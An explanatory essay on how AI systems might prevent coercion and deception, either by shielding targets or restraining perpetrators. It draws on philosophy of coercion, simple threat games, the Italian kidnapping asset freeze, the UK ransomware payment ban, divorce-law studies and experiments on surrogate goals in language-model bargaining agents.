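# Shielding potential victims or restraining would-be perpetrators: two ways an AI could prevent coercion and deception

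## How coercion and deception work, and where a protector can step in

Coercion means getting someone to do something by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and fraud is deception for gain. Families, banks, police forces and courts have long tried to prevent both coercion and deception. AI systems now help by screening calls, flagging odd payments and refusing to write extortion letters. Their role may well grow. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in AI from passive assistance toward proactive action, as users give software agents more permissions.

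A protector is an AI system that tries to prevent coercion or deception between other parties, whether people or systems. It can help the target so that a threat or lie fails, which is called shielding, or act on the would-be perpetrator so that they don't threaten or lie in the first place, which is called restraint.

Two versions of one case show how coercion differs from deception. In both, a man has copied private files from a woman's laptop. In the blackmail version, he writes that he will publish them unless she pays him 2,000 dollars by Friday. In the fake-bank version, he never mentions the files, but uses what he learned from them to pose as an employee of her bank. He phones her, says that thieves are emptying her account, and asks her to move 2,000 dollars to a "safe account", which is his own.

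### The parts of a threat and the parts of a lie

The blackmail consists of a demand (the 2,000 dollars), a threatened harm (publication), some credibility, and the woman's fallback option. The threat is credible if she has reason to expect him to carry it out when she refuses. Her fallback option is the situation she would be in after refusing, which is good if her family and employer already know what the files contain and poor if she would lose her job over their publication. She pays when refusing looks worse to her than paying, and game theorists assign numbers to this comparison.

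The fake bank scam relies on a false claim, a channel that carries it (the phone line), the victim's trust in the caller, and an act based on the claim (the transfer). Her fallback option matters little, because she thinks she is rescuing her own money. A woman with nothing to hide and a good lawyer might make the transfer just as quickly.

A protector can go after any of these parts, usually from either side:

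| Part | Shielding the woman | Restraining the man |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Bind her in advance never to pay, and let him know it | Refuse to draft or send his message |
| Threatened harm | Encrypt the files before he gets to them | Delete his copies |
| Credibility | Check whether he has the files at all | Close the accounts he would publish from |
| Fallback option | Find her a lawyer, or an employer's promise to keep her on | No direct means |
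| False claim | Tell her that the bank never asks for such transfers | Refuse to write his script |
| Channel | Screen her incoming calls | Cut off his phone line |
| Trust | Have her ring the bank on the number on her card | Deny him the tools that imitate the bank's number |
| Act that relies on the claim | Let her set a waiting period on large transfers | Deny him an account that can receive the money |

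The two versions overlap when the blackmailer is bluffing. If he never got the files, his message is both a lie and a threat, and exposing the lie also removes the threat. If he does have them, the truth will not protect her in that way, and the protector has to address the harm or the fallback option. The philosopher Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is still likely to be a different and worse wrong than a false warning about harm from another source. The fake bank's story about thieves is such a warning, whereas the bluffing blackmailer presents himself as the source of the harm.

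### Worse off than what?

The definition of coercion depends on the words "worse off", which require a point of comparison. Most modern discussion of this problem goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. The situation used for comparison in both cases is called the baseline. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, the course of events people would normally expect, from a moral baseline, the course of events morality requires.

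In a street robbery the two baselines agree, since people neither expect nor deserve to be shot for keeping their wallets. In Nozick's best-known example they disagree. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer against the statistical baseline, because the slave would otherwise get the usual beating, but a threat against the moral baseline, because nobody may beat him or own him at all. Nozick settled such conflicts by using the course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him.

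Critics have objected to nearly every part of this account. Kiener reports objections to how Nozick describes the baselines and to the weight he gives the recipient's preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. In his example, retold in the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a less attractive offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer, whose own theory relies on a moral baseline, accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

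Blackmail is an especially hard case. If the woman's files hold medical records, publication makes her worse off by either baseline. If they prove that she has been stealing from a charity, the answer is less clear by the moral baseline, since she may have no right to secrecy. Kiener discusses a similar case, in which someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, so some theorists locate the wrong in tying a legitimate act to an unrelated demand.

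A protector that restrains people has to decide, message by message, what counts as coercion. "Pay the invoice or I will see you in court" has the same form as the blackmailer's letter, and the two differ only in how they compare with a baseline. A protector that shields the woman by encrypting her files or finding her a lawyer can mostly avoid that decision. This advantage of shielding shrinks once she asks the protector to screen her messages, because screening requires the same judgement.

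The fallback option gives shielding a further advantage, as an example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg shows. A millionaire offers to pay for treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg considered this offer coercive even though the millionaire did not cause her need. David Zimmerman held that an offer is coercive only if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers bad wages while blocking work elsewhere. Under either definition, a protector that only stops the millionaire from making the offer leaves the child untreated. If the protector instead finds another way to pay for the treatment, the mother no longer depends on him.

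### The target's situation or the coercer's power

Nozick listed the conditions under which one person coerces another. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the coercer aims to keep the target from some action and announces a consequence that makes the action less attractive. The target finds the announcement credible and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

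Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, sorts these conditions by party and finds that the theories rely almost entirely on the ones about the target. The coercer only has to issue a threat with a certain intention and a certain belief about its effect, which a child with a water pistol could do as well as a man with a gun. Anderson calls such theories coercee-focused because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes, which is also why they need a baseline. He wants a coercer-focused theory that starts from what the coercer is able and willing to do.

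A theory based on the target's situation favors shielding. If a protector ensures that the target doesn't believe the threat or can bear its consequence, one of Nozick's conditions fails and, by his list, no coercion has taken place. Oddly, the list also implies that if the woman refuses and the man publishes everything, nobody has coerced her, because she did not do as he asked. Anderson argues instead that the man has coerced her whether or not she gives in, provided that he had real power over her. The dispute affects how one scores a protector, because a count of how many targets pay would record her refusal as a success even though her files are on the internet.

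Anderson's case for looking at the coercer starts from the puzzle of why threats often succeed even when the coercer would gain nothing by carrying them out. Once the woman has refused, publishing the files gains the man nothing and may bring the police to his door. She can work this out and should refuse, so he should expect her refusal and not bother to threaten. Anderson's explanation for why such threats work is unequal power. When someone can easily do great damage and would lose little by it, it would be foolish to rely on his being too rational to do it, and publishing files takes only a few clicks. Reputation also makes threats credible. A gang that extorts money every week has a reason to punish this week's refusal, so that next week's target pays. Bluffers are believed because others have carried out their threats, and too many bluffers would make threats less believable.

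Targets can also bluff by pretending not to care, but a failed bluff hurts them far more than it hurts the coercer. Anderson says that mass non-violent resistance can make threats futile when refusal is widespread and organised, but does little when people try it piecemeal. Shielding one target by helping her refuse may therefore leave her to suffer the threatened harm, whereas a habit of refusal among many targets removes the reason to threaten any of them.

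A coercer chooses his target, probes for weak points, raises the threat when it suits him and returns with new demands. Giving in to him may make him more powerful, and a protection that works against one threat may not work against the next. I think this is the best philosophical argument for reducing the coercer's power directly.

Anderson's theory directs attention to the coercer's power, but it does not require acting against the coercer, because power in his sense is always power over a particular person. In a later article, *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) allows that an attempt at coercion fails if the target neutralises the coercer's power beforehand, by defending herself or making a threat of her own. Encrypting the files in time neutralises the man's power as surely as seizing his laptop would.

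The later article also implies that restraining a perpetrator can itself be coercion, which supporters of restraint have to accept. Anderson contrasts a "pressure" approach, on which coercion works through threats that weigh on the will, with an "enforcement" approach, on which it works through a power to disable people or broadly constrain what they can do. Handcuffing a man is a model case of coercion on the enforcement approach but does not count as coercion on the pressure approach. Anderson suggests that the power to shut someone out of banking and credit may belong in the same family as handcuffing. If so, a protector that locks the blackmailer out of his accounts is coercing him. That need not make it wrong. A police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon coerces him too, and Immanuel Kant defended such coercion as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom. But restraint does need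 its own justification, especially for those who understand freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you.

Blackmail fits the enforcement approach less neatly than robbery, because publication hurts the woman's interests but doesn't stop her from acting. For Anderson, blackmail over someone's sexuality or ancestry is close to the central cases when exposure could endanger them or exclude them from ordinary life. He is less interested in blackmail over hidden wrongdoing, because the victim put herself in the blackmailer's power.

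### Guardians, handlers and managers

Shielding prevents coercion or deception by changing the target's situation so that a threat or lie fails. Restraint does so by removing or blocking the would-be perpetrator's ability to threaten or deceive. We can tell them apart by looking at both parties once the measure is in place. After shielding, the man can still write and phone as he likes, but he gains nothing by it. After restraint, he has no means of exploiting the woman's exposure, even though she is as exposed as she was before.

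Punishment is different, since it comes after the act. The prospect of it may deter the blackmailer, but deterrence changes his reasons for acting without limiting what he can do. Prison both punishes him for the threat he made and restrains him from making others.

The remaining measures act on what lies between the two parties: the phone network, the payment system, and the platform where the files would appear. Criminologists account for such measures in routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. In this theory, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. "Guardian" at first covered anyone who discourages crime, but later writers split the role in three, as Elffers (2023) recounts in *On preventive guardianship*. In *Those Who Discourage Crime*, Felson credits the criminologist John Eck with this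 scheme, in which guardians watch over targets, handlers watch over offenders, and managers watch over places.

Shielding is broadly the work of a guardian, and restraint is the work of a handler, though restraint fits its role less closely. Felson's handler was originally a parent, who influences a child through affection and by knowing what the child is up to. Felson treats coercion as a backup. DocMcKee's *Crime Science* also counts probation and parole authorities as handlers, and they are closer to what restraint means here. An AI model that refuses to write a blackmail letter is a handler in this stricter sense, even if it knows nothing about the person asking beyond the request.

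Place managers organise a space, control who gets in and regulate what people do there, according to *Place Managers and Crime Places*, which discusses places such as bars, hotels and buses. With a small stretch, the idea also covers a bank's payment system or a social network. In *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention*, Sampson, Eck and Dunham (2010) call those who regulate the conduct of guardians, handlers and managers "super controllers". A financial regulator that sets rules for banks would be one. An AI protector needs similar oversight. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a security agent that monitors household devices must itself be monitored.

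Felson also ranks people in all three roles by responsibility. Family and friends tend to act most readily and directly, followed by employees assigned the task, employees who happen to notice something, and finally bystanders. An assistant that works only for the woman resembles the employee assigned the task. A general-purpose chatbot that comes across the man's draft is more like an office worker who spots a stranger in the corridor. It is uncertain whether the ranking carries over to software, since a program does not share a bystander's reluctance to get involved, but it is still a reason to ask whose job the protection is.

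Roles can blur. Felson gives the example of a fight brewing in a tavern. An owner who tells the two men to take it outside is acting as a place manager, while someone who tries to stop them from fighting at all is acting as a handler. By the same reasoning, a social network that deletes the blackmailer's post to keep its own pages clean is acting as a manager, and he can still post elsewhere. If it works with other networks so that he can't publish anywhere, it is restraining him.

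### Two hard cases

Suppose a protector finds out that the caller is not from the bank and says so publicly. This shields the people he phones next, because they know his claim is false, but it may also restrain or punish him. If the notice carries his name and photograph and appears wherever he goes, people may stop believing him even when he tells the truth, and he may lose his work. John Stuart Mill thought that social stigma could be as effective as law, and compared exclusion from the means of earning one's bread to imprisonment. Whether a notice is shielding or restraint depends on what it says and how widely it spreads. Sending "This number does not belong to your bank" to the people he is calling is shielding, while a permanent public mark on the man is restraint with some punishment mixed in. A protector that privately tells him to stop or face exposure is making a threat of the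 same form as the blackmailer's.

Freezing a payment in transit is harder to classify as shielding or restraint. In the fake bank case, the woman has ordered the transfer, and her real bank holds it for a day. If she asked for such a delay when she opened the account, the hold is shielding, because she committed to it in advance to guard against her own later mistake. If the bank instead blocks the man's account, so that nobody can send him money, that is restraint. If it holds this one transfer under its own rules, it is acting as the manager of a place, and both parties lose an option for the day. She loses little if the call was a fraud, since she would not want the payment to go through if she knew the truth.

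In the blackmail case, the same freeze can hurt her. She knows exactly what she is paying for, and when the money doesn't arrive by Friday, the man may publish. The bank has removed her option to comply and left her with her fallback option, however poor. The effect reverses if everyone knows beforehand that the bank stops such payments. The man then has little reason to send the letter, and the freeze protects her as her own promise never to pay would, without requiring her to be brave.

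## Shielding people from threats

The blackmailer with the stolen files writes his letter because he expects to gain by it. A protector that makes the letter unprofitable prevents the threat without finding him or reading what he writes. This is most useful when nobody can reach the threatener. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), most of the criminal groups that attack the UK with ransomware are after money and operate from Russia. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals data so that criminals can demand a ransom for it. A British hospital can't seize these groups' computers, but it can try to make ransomware attacks on it unprofitable.

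### When a threat pays

A simple game shows how much shielding that takes. A threatener demands 30 units of any currency from a target and threatens her with a harm equivalent to losing 100. If she refuses, there is a 50% chance that he carries out the threat. He loses the equivalent of 5 units in time and risk by making the threat, and would lose another 10 by carrying it out.

The target loses 30 if she pays. Refusing gives her a 50% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 50, so she pays. The threatener ends up with 30 − 5 = 25.

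Now suppose a protector cuts the harm to 40, perhaps by helping her tell her employer about the files first. Refusing now costs her 20 on average, so she would reject a demand for 30. But she would still pay just under 20, and since the threat costs the threatener 5 to make, he would profit by almost 15. He gives up only when the most she would pay, which is half the harm, no longer covers that 5. This happens when the harm is 10 or less. The protector therefore has to remove nine tenths of the original harm to stop the blackmail, and removing less only reduces what she pays.

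Making the threat harder to make also helps. If encryption and good passwords raise the effort he needs to get the files from 5 to 20, a harm of 40 is already low enough.

The target can also refuse more often than her interest at that moment would suggest. Let r be the probability that she refuses a demand for 30. The threatener gets the 30 with probability 1 − r. With probability r he gets nothing and faces an average cost of 5, because he carries out half of his threats at a cost of 10. After the 5 for making the threat, his expected profit is

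(1 − r) × 30 − r × 5 − 5 = 25 − 35r.

This stays positive until r reaches 25/35, or about 0.71, so targets have to refuse about five threats in seven before the threatener does better by making none.

Reducing the harm and refusing more often reinforce each other, because a smaller harm limits what he can ask for:

| Harm to the target | Highest demand she would pay (just under) | His profit if she pays it | Refusal rate at which the threat stops paying |
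|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a harm of 100, the required refusal rate is 0.82 rather than 0.71, because the threatener could have demanded almost 50 instead of 30. Very large demands require almost universal refusal. If a target would pay 1,000 and the threatener's costs stay the same, the rate must reach 0.99.

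The game also shows why refusing is hard. Once the threat has arrived, a target loses 50 on average if she refuses and 30 if she pays. Refusing benefits her only if it keeps threats from arriving.

### Binding refusal

A threatener who knows these numbers will not believe a target who merely says that she never pays. Before he picks his victim, she has to make paying impossible, or at least worse for her than refusing. The economist Thomas Schelling made this tactic famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can become stronger by giving up options where the other side can see it. The target could put her savings under a rule that she cannot quickly change and tell potential threateners about it. A threatener who believes her expects to lose 5 by making the threat and another 5, on average, by carrying it out, so he leaves her alone.

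Software may be better than people at committing to refuse a threat. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan on conflict between AI systems, suggests that advanced systems could make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. If an assistant bound in this way controlled the woman's payments, it could keep refusing on Friday, however frightened she was by then.

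One target gains little by refusing if others like her pay, since a threatener who cannot tell them apart responds to how they behave on average. Each payment may also encourage further threats. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an estimate by Brandt and Sandler that every concession to terrorist hostage-takers leads to two or three more abductions. A hostage's family still has strong reasons to pay, so some governments have tried to take the choice away. In the game, a fine of more than 20 for paying would do this by making the target better off refusing, even after she has been threatened.

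#### Italy's asset freeze

Italy suffered hundreds of kidnappings for ransom in the 1970s and 1980s. The authorities could choose whether to freeze the assets of a victim's family until a law of March 1991 made the freeze mandatory. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping.

Kidnapping nearly disappeared, but most of the decline came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 688 kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. Of these, 511 took place from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year. The average fell to about ten a year between 1985 and 1994, and there were few kidnappings after that. Many observers credit the freeze, or the growing profits of the drugs trade, which gave the gangs safer ways to make money. Barbieri and Mete treat both as contributing factors but give more weight to party politics and the conduct of the police.

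Cesare Casella's kidnapping shows what a victim's family faces. The ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, seized him in Pavia in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire, then lowered the demand to one billion. The family paid in August. The kidnappers called the money a first instalment and demanded two billion more, which they had raised to five billion by June 1989. Meanwhile, a magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, before the law required it. On Christmas Eve 1989, an armed police unit ambushed the kidnappers at a staged ransom payment and captured one of them. Casella freed himself at the end of January 1990, after two years in captivity. Paying did not secure his release, which supports those who want to forbid ransom payments. But the freeze did not bring him home quickly either, and a family with only its own case to judge by could hardly have known which course was safer.

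Better evidence on individual victims comes from a study by Detotto and colleagues of 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. Captivity was significantly shorter once the freeze had become mandatory. In their model, a kidnapper decides each day whether to take the current offer or hold out for a larger one, at the risk that the police catch him or the hostage escapes or dies. He holds out longer if the offer starts low or rises quickly. A freeze could plausibly both lower the first offer and slow its rise, so the model alone does not determine whether captivity becomes longer or shorter.

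Detotto and colleagues found that their measure of how likely the police were to catch kidnappers had no significant effect on the length of captivity. They conclude that cutting the gains from kidnapping may reduce its harm more than spending on enforcement does. This supports shielding, but their sample includes only hostages who survived. Another 28 died in the same period, so the finding cannot show whether the freeze made kidnappers more likely to kill. The study also compares the years before and after 1991, when much else was changing in Italy.

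#### The UK's ban on ransomware payments

On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office announced a plan to ban UK public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The ban would cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs, and the government intended to put it into law through its National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the government gave no timetable and did not say how it would enforce the ban. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that organisations that break the ban could face fines, and that it would also apply when criminals steal data without locking any computers.

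One weakness of the ban as a commitment is that attackers have to know whom it binds, and they may not. They can easily recognise a hospital, but may not recognise a company that runs part of the power grid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government will privately tell organisations if it classes them as critical infrastructure, but will not publish a full list. Martin asked a government spokesperson why the ban would deter criminals if they could not tell which victims it covered, and got no answer.

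The commitment may also fail when the harm is greatest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, has said there will be exemptions for national security. The exemptions are understandable, since few governments would let a city lose power rather than allow a ransom to be paid. But a ban with exemptions gives gangs a reason to aim for damage that no minister could tolerate, such as shutting down a power station, because the victim might then be allowed to pay.

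The UK's size may also limit the ban's effect. Help Net Security describes a workshop that the defence think tank RUSI held in early 2025 for 38 participants, including security chiefs, insurers and officials. Some of them doubted that the ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers take whatever victims they find and the UK probably accounts for a single-digit percentage of victims. A rough calculation supports this doubt. Suppose that 30 percent of victims worldwide pay, that 5 percent of victims are British, and that British victims pay as often as others. If every British victim stopped paying, the worldwide share of victims who pay would fall only to 28.5 percent. The planned ban would do less than that, because it leaves most private companies free to pay.

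Earlier plans would have required private victims to tell officials before paying, giving the government a chance to stop payments that broke sanctions law. Martin reports that the December announcement dropped any such mechanism, so companies outside the ban need only disclose a payment after making it.

More than 70 percent of ransomware victims refused to pay in 2025, the highest share on record, according to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis cited by Help Net Security. Total payments fell for the second year running, to about 820 million dollars, but the crime continued. The game shows how this can happen. A refusal rate of 0.71 ends a threat that earns 30 and costs 5 to make, but a gang that can send out attacks cheaply and collect a huge sum from the occasional victim can still profit when far more victims refuse.

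Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that a ban on ransom payments will stop the attacks, but thinks it could push organisations to become better at withstanding them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. A hospital that knows it cannot pay has a strong reason to keep working backups. Those backups reduce the harm from an attack, which lowers the share of victims who must refuse to pay for attackers to be deterred.

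#### The threatener who committed first

Binding refusal works only if the threatener learns of it before committing to the threat. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems bargaining over a resource. Each locks a successor into demanding 60 percent, but can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either learns what the other has done. Since the demands total 120 percent, neither successor can get its share or back down.

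Blackmail can go wrong in the same way. The man might set a program to publish the files on Friday unless money arrives, then learn that the woman has already made herself unable to pay. She loses 100 when she could have lost 30, and he gains nothing.

How much this matters depends on how many threateners ignore the commitment or hear of it too late. Suppose every potential threatener would threaten a target who has not committed to refusing, and she would pay 30 each time. After she commits, a share q of them threaten her anyway. If they carry out half of these threats, she loses an average of 50q per potential threatener, so the commitment helps her as long as q is below 0.6. If they have all bound themselves to carry out their threats, she loses 100q, and q has to be below 0.3. A protector should therefore set up the refusal early and make it easy to verify, because a refusal that is secret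 or begins after the threat has arrived deters nobody and prevents her from paying, which is her cheapest option.

### Better fallback options

A threat also loses force if the target has somewhere to go. The best evidence for this comes from changes in divorce law. American states used to require either the consent of both spouses or proof that one was at fault, so a violent husband could refuse his consent and leave his wife to prove her case in court. In 1969, Governor Ronald Reagan signed a law that introduced unilateral divorce in California, allowing either spouse to divorce without the other's consent. Many states followed, as the NBER's *Divorce Laws and Family Violence* recounts.

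The states changed their laws at different times, so Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, could compare families in states that had reformed with families elsewhere. After the reform, domestic violence fell by roughly 30 percent for both men and women, and suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 percent. The evidence on killings is weaker. In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Wolfers call the fall in the number of women murdered by their partners suggestive, and they find no discernible effect on the number of men murdered by theirs.

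They describe two ways the reform could reduce violence. Some people leave violent marriages they could not have left before. Others stay, but gain bargaining power because both spouses know that leaving is possible. In the second case, the law protects a wife even if she never sees a lawyer, because her husband knows she could leave if he hits her. Nobody has to identify him as violent or prove what he did, and no authority has to watch the household. Of the evidence on shielding people from threats, this comes closest to showing that it can work across a whole population.

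The comparison still depends on the assumption that, without the new laws, violence would have changed in similar ways in reforming and non-reforming states. If policing or attitudes to women's work were also changing faster in the states that reformed early, those changes may have caused some of the fall. Because the states reformed at different times, this is less likely than in the Italian case, where the whole country changed its law at once.

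A right to leave also does little against a threat to harm someone for leaving. If a man tells his wife "go, and I will find you," a better fallback for her would have to include a safe address and people around her who would notice him coming. An assistant that helps her plan to leave has to keep the plan off any device he can open.

Money is a more doubtful remedy than the right to leave, because a violent partner can demand it. In the game, giving a target money could make threats more attractive. Suppose a woman has only 10 of her own. Her partner can extract no more than that, however frightened she is, and since threatening her costs him 5, he gains 5. A charity then gives her another 30. If the money also makes it easier for her to leave, the harm he can threaten may fall from 100 to 40. She would then refuse a demand for 30 but still give up almost 20, which raises his gain to almost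 15. The gift would have to reduce the harm to 20 to leave him no better off than before.

She may still be much better off with the money, so this is a reason to give it in a form that a partner can't easily take, not to withhold it. A private account, a rent payment made directly to a new landlord, or a reserved place in a shelter improves her fallback without adding much to what he can demand.

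### Training people to resist

Sexual coercion by an acquaintance usually leaves no time for commitments or lawyers, so the target's own response matters more. The Canadian psychologist Charlene Senn and her colleagues tested whether training could improve that response. They published their method in *Sexual assault resistance education for university women* (Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues, 2013) two years before the first results, which makes it harder for researchers to select favorable outcomes afterwards.

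The trial randomly assigned 893 first-year university women to either a programme called Enhanced Assess, Acknowledge, Act or a selection of brochures. The programme drew on research into how women successfully resist coercion by men they know, as Hobden, Thurston and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Evaluation of Strategies Used to Maximize Intervention Fidelity*. The team trained and supervised its facilitators and gave them detailed manuals so that every group of women would receive the same course.

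*Secondary and 2-Year Outcomes of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program* (Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues, 2017) followed the women for two years. It measured their experiences of sexual assault, knowledge of effective resistance, perception of their own risk, confidence in defending themselves, and acceptance of common myths about rape. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the studies of kidnapping or divorce, because the two groups should have differed only by chance before the training began.

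*I Felt Powerful and Confident* by Crann, Senn and colleagues (2021) examines how the women used the training and describes the programme as effective. Of 445 women who had taken it, 42 percent used at least one of its strategies in the following two years, and most reported that their efforts had stopped an attack. These reports are useful but less reliable than the comparison between the groups, because a woman who got away cannot know what would have happened if she had acted differently.

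In terms of the game, such training mainly lowers the chance that the man can do what he intends. It works even if he does not know about it, which is an advantage over a binding refusal, since that is useless if the threatener has never heard of it. However, a man who cannot tell which women have taken the course has little reason to treat any of them differently. The training therefore protects the women who take it, but deters him only if it becomes common. Critics also object that it leaves the work of prevention to women.

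### Surrogate goals

A target who refuses to give in may still be harmed, because a threatener who misjudged her may carry out his threat. Surrogate goals are a way to make that outcome harmless when an AI agent does the bargaining. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives the agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

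*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent in advance to treat a threat to burn 100 dollars exactly as it would treat the threat of the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses her 100 dollars but Bob's reputation is unharmed.

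Suppose Bob's agent in the earlier game refuses 40 percent of the time, perhaps because it sometimes thinks the threat is a bluff. Against the real threat, Bob loses on average 0.6 × 30 = 18 in payments and 0.4 × 50 = 20 in harm, or 38 in all. Against the surrogate threat, he loses only the 18 in payments. Alice's expected profit is 25 − 35 × 0.4 = 11 either way, so she has no reason to object to the surrogate.

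Surrogate goals belong to a wider class that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni describes these as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems could agree to bargain as before but, if they fail to reach a deal, to simulate a war and honor the result. The parties only have to agree that a harmless version of their conflict is better than a real one, even if they disagree about what a fair deal would be.

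With the surrogate goal, Bob's agent still gives in 60 percent of the time, so Alice goes on extorting money from him. A binding refusal would spare him any loss if it deterred everyone. But each threatener who ignored it would leave him 50 worse off on average, compared with 18 for each threatener he faces with the surrogate goal. With these numbers, the binding refusal is better for Bob only if fewer than 36 percent of threateners ignore it. Surrogate goals therefore make most sense where deterrence is unreliable and carrying out the threat would be disastrous.

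#### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas, which a sensible agent should ignore.

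The models had to either give in or refuse, and the team sampled each answer 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in. A modified model succeeded if it gave in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made success trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. So before adding any surrogate goal, the team wrote longer instructions to produce more varied and sensible behavior.

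They then compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired answers. The third had three steps. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated that threat into the ordinary one, and finally answered the translated version in a fresh context, with no indication that the original threat was harmless. The fourth was the same, except that they fine-tuned a model to do the translating.

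Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses to ordinary threats. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. To check for side effects, the team also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a well-made surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios as it did before it had the goal. For instance, it should not start spending Bob's money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

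| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in behavior when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Simple prompt with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it has small side effects. The simple prompt lowered some models' scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with that prompt, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. However, the three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

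These results show that a surrogate goal is technically feasible in simple cases. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the methods may rank differently on newer models. More importantly, the experiments measured how an agent responds to a threat to burn money, but not whether anyone would choose to make that threat, because no threatener took part. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

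#### Objections to surrogate goals

Alice will use the surrogate threat only if she believes that Bob's agent takes it as seriously as a real one. Even then she has no reason to prefer it, because both threats bring her the same profit. One remedy is to make the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. Another, which DiGiovanni builds into his definition, is to make it care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out a drawback of the first remedy. If Alice carelessly overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens Bob's business anyway, his agent will be less willing to give in than he would want, with real damage at stake.

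A deeper problem is that once refusal has become harmless, Bob wants his agent to refuse more often. Suppose it refuses 80 percent of surrogate threats instead of 40 percent. Alice's expected profit then falls from 11 to −3, and she does better to ignore the surrogate goal and go back to the harmful threat. Bob need not plan to make his agent tougher. If he replaces his agents from time to time and keeps those that bring in the most money, he will tend to end up with ones that refuse more often.

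DiGiovanni treats this as a form of moral hazard, like the carelessness that insurance can encourage, and discusses two conditions that might reassure Alice. The first is that Bob's agent makes the same demands whether or not she takes part in the arrangement. The second is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that she would not take part. An agent that demands 60 percent of a disputed resource from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it expected real conflict. Which condition Alice should insist on is still an open question, and checking either one requires verifying how an agent would have acted in circumstances that never arose.

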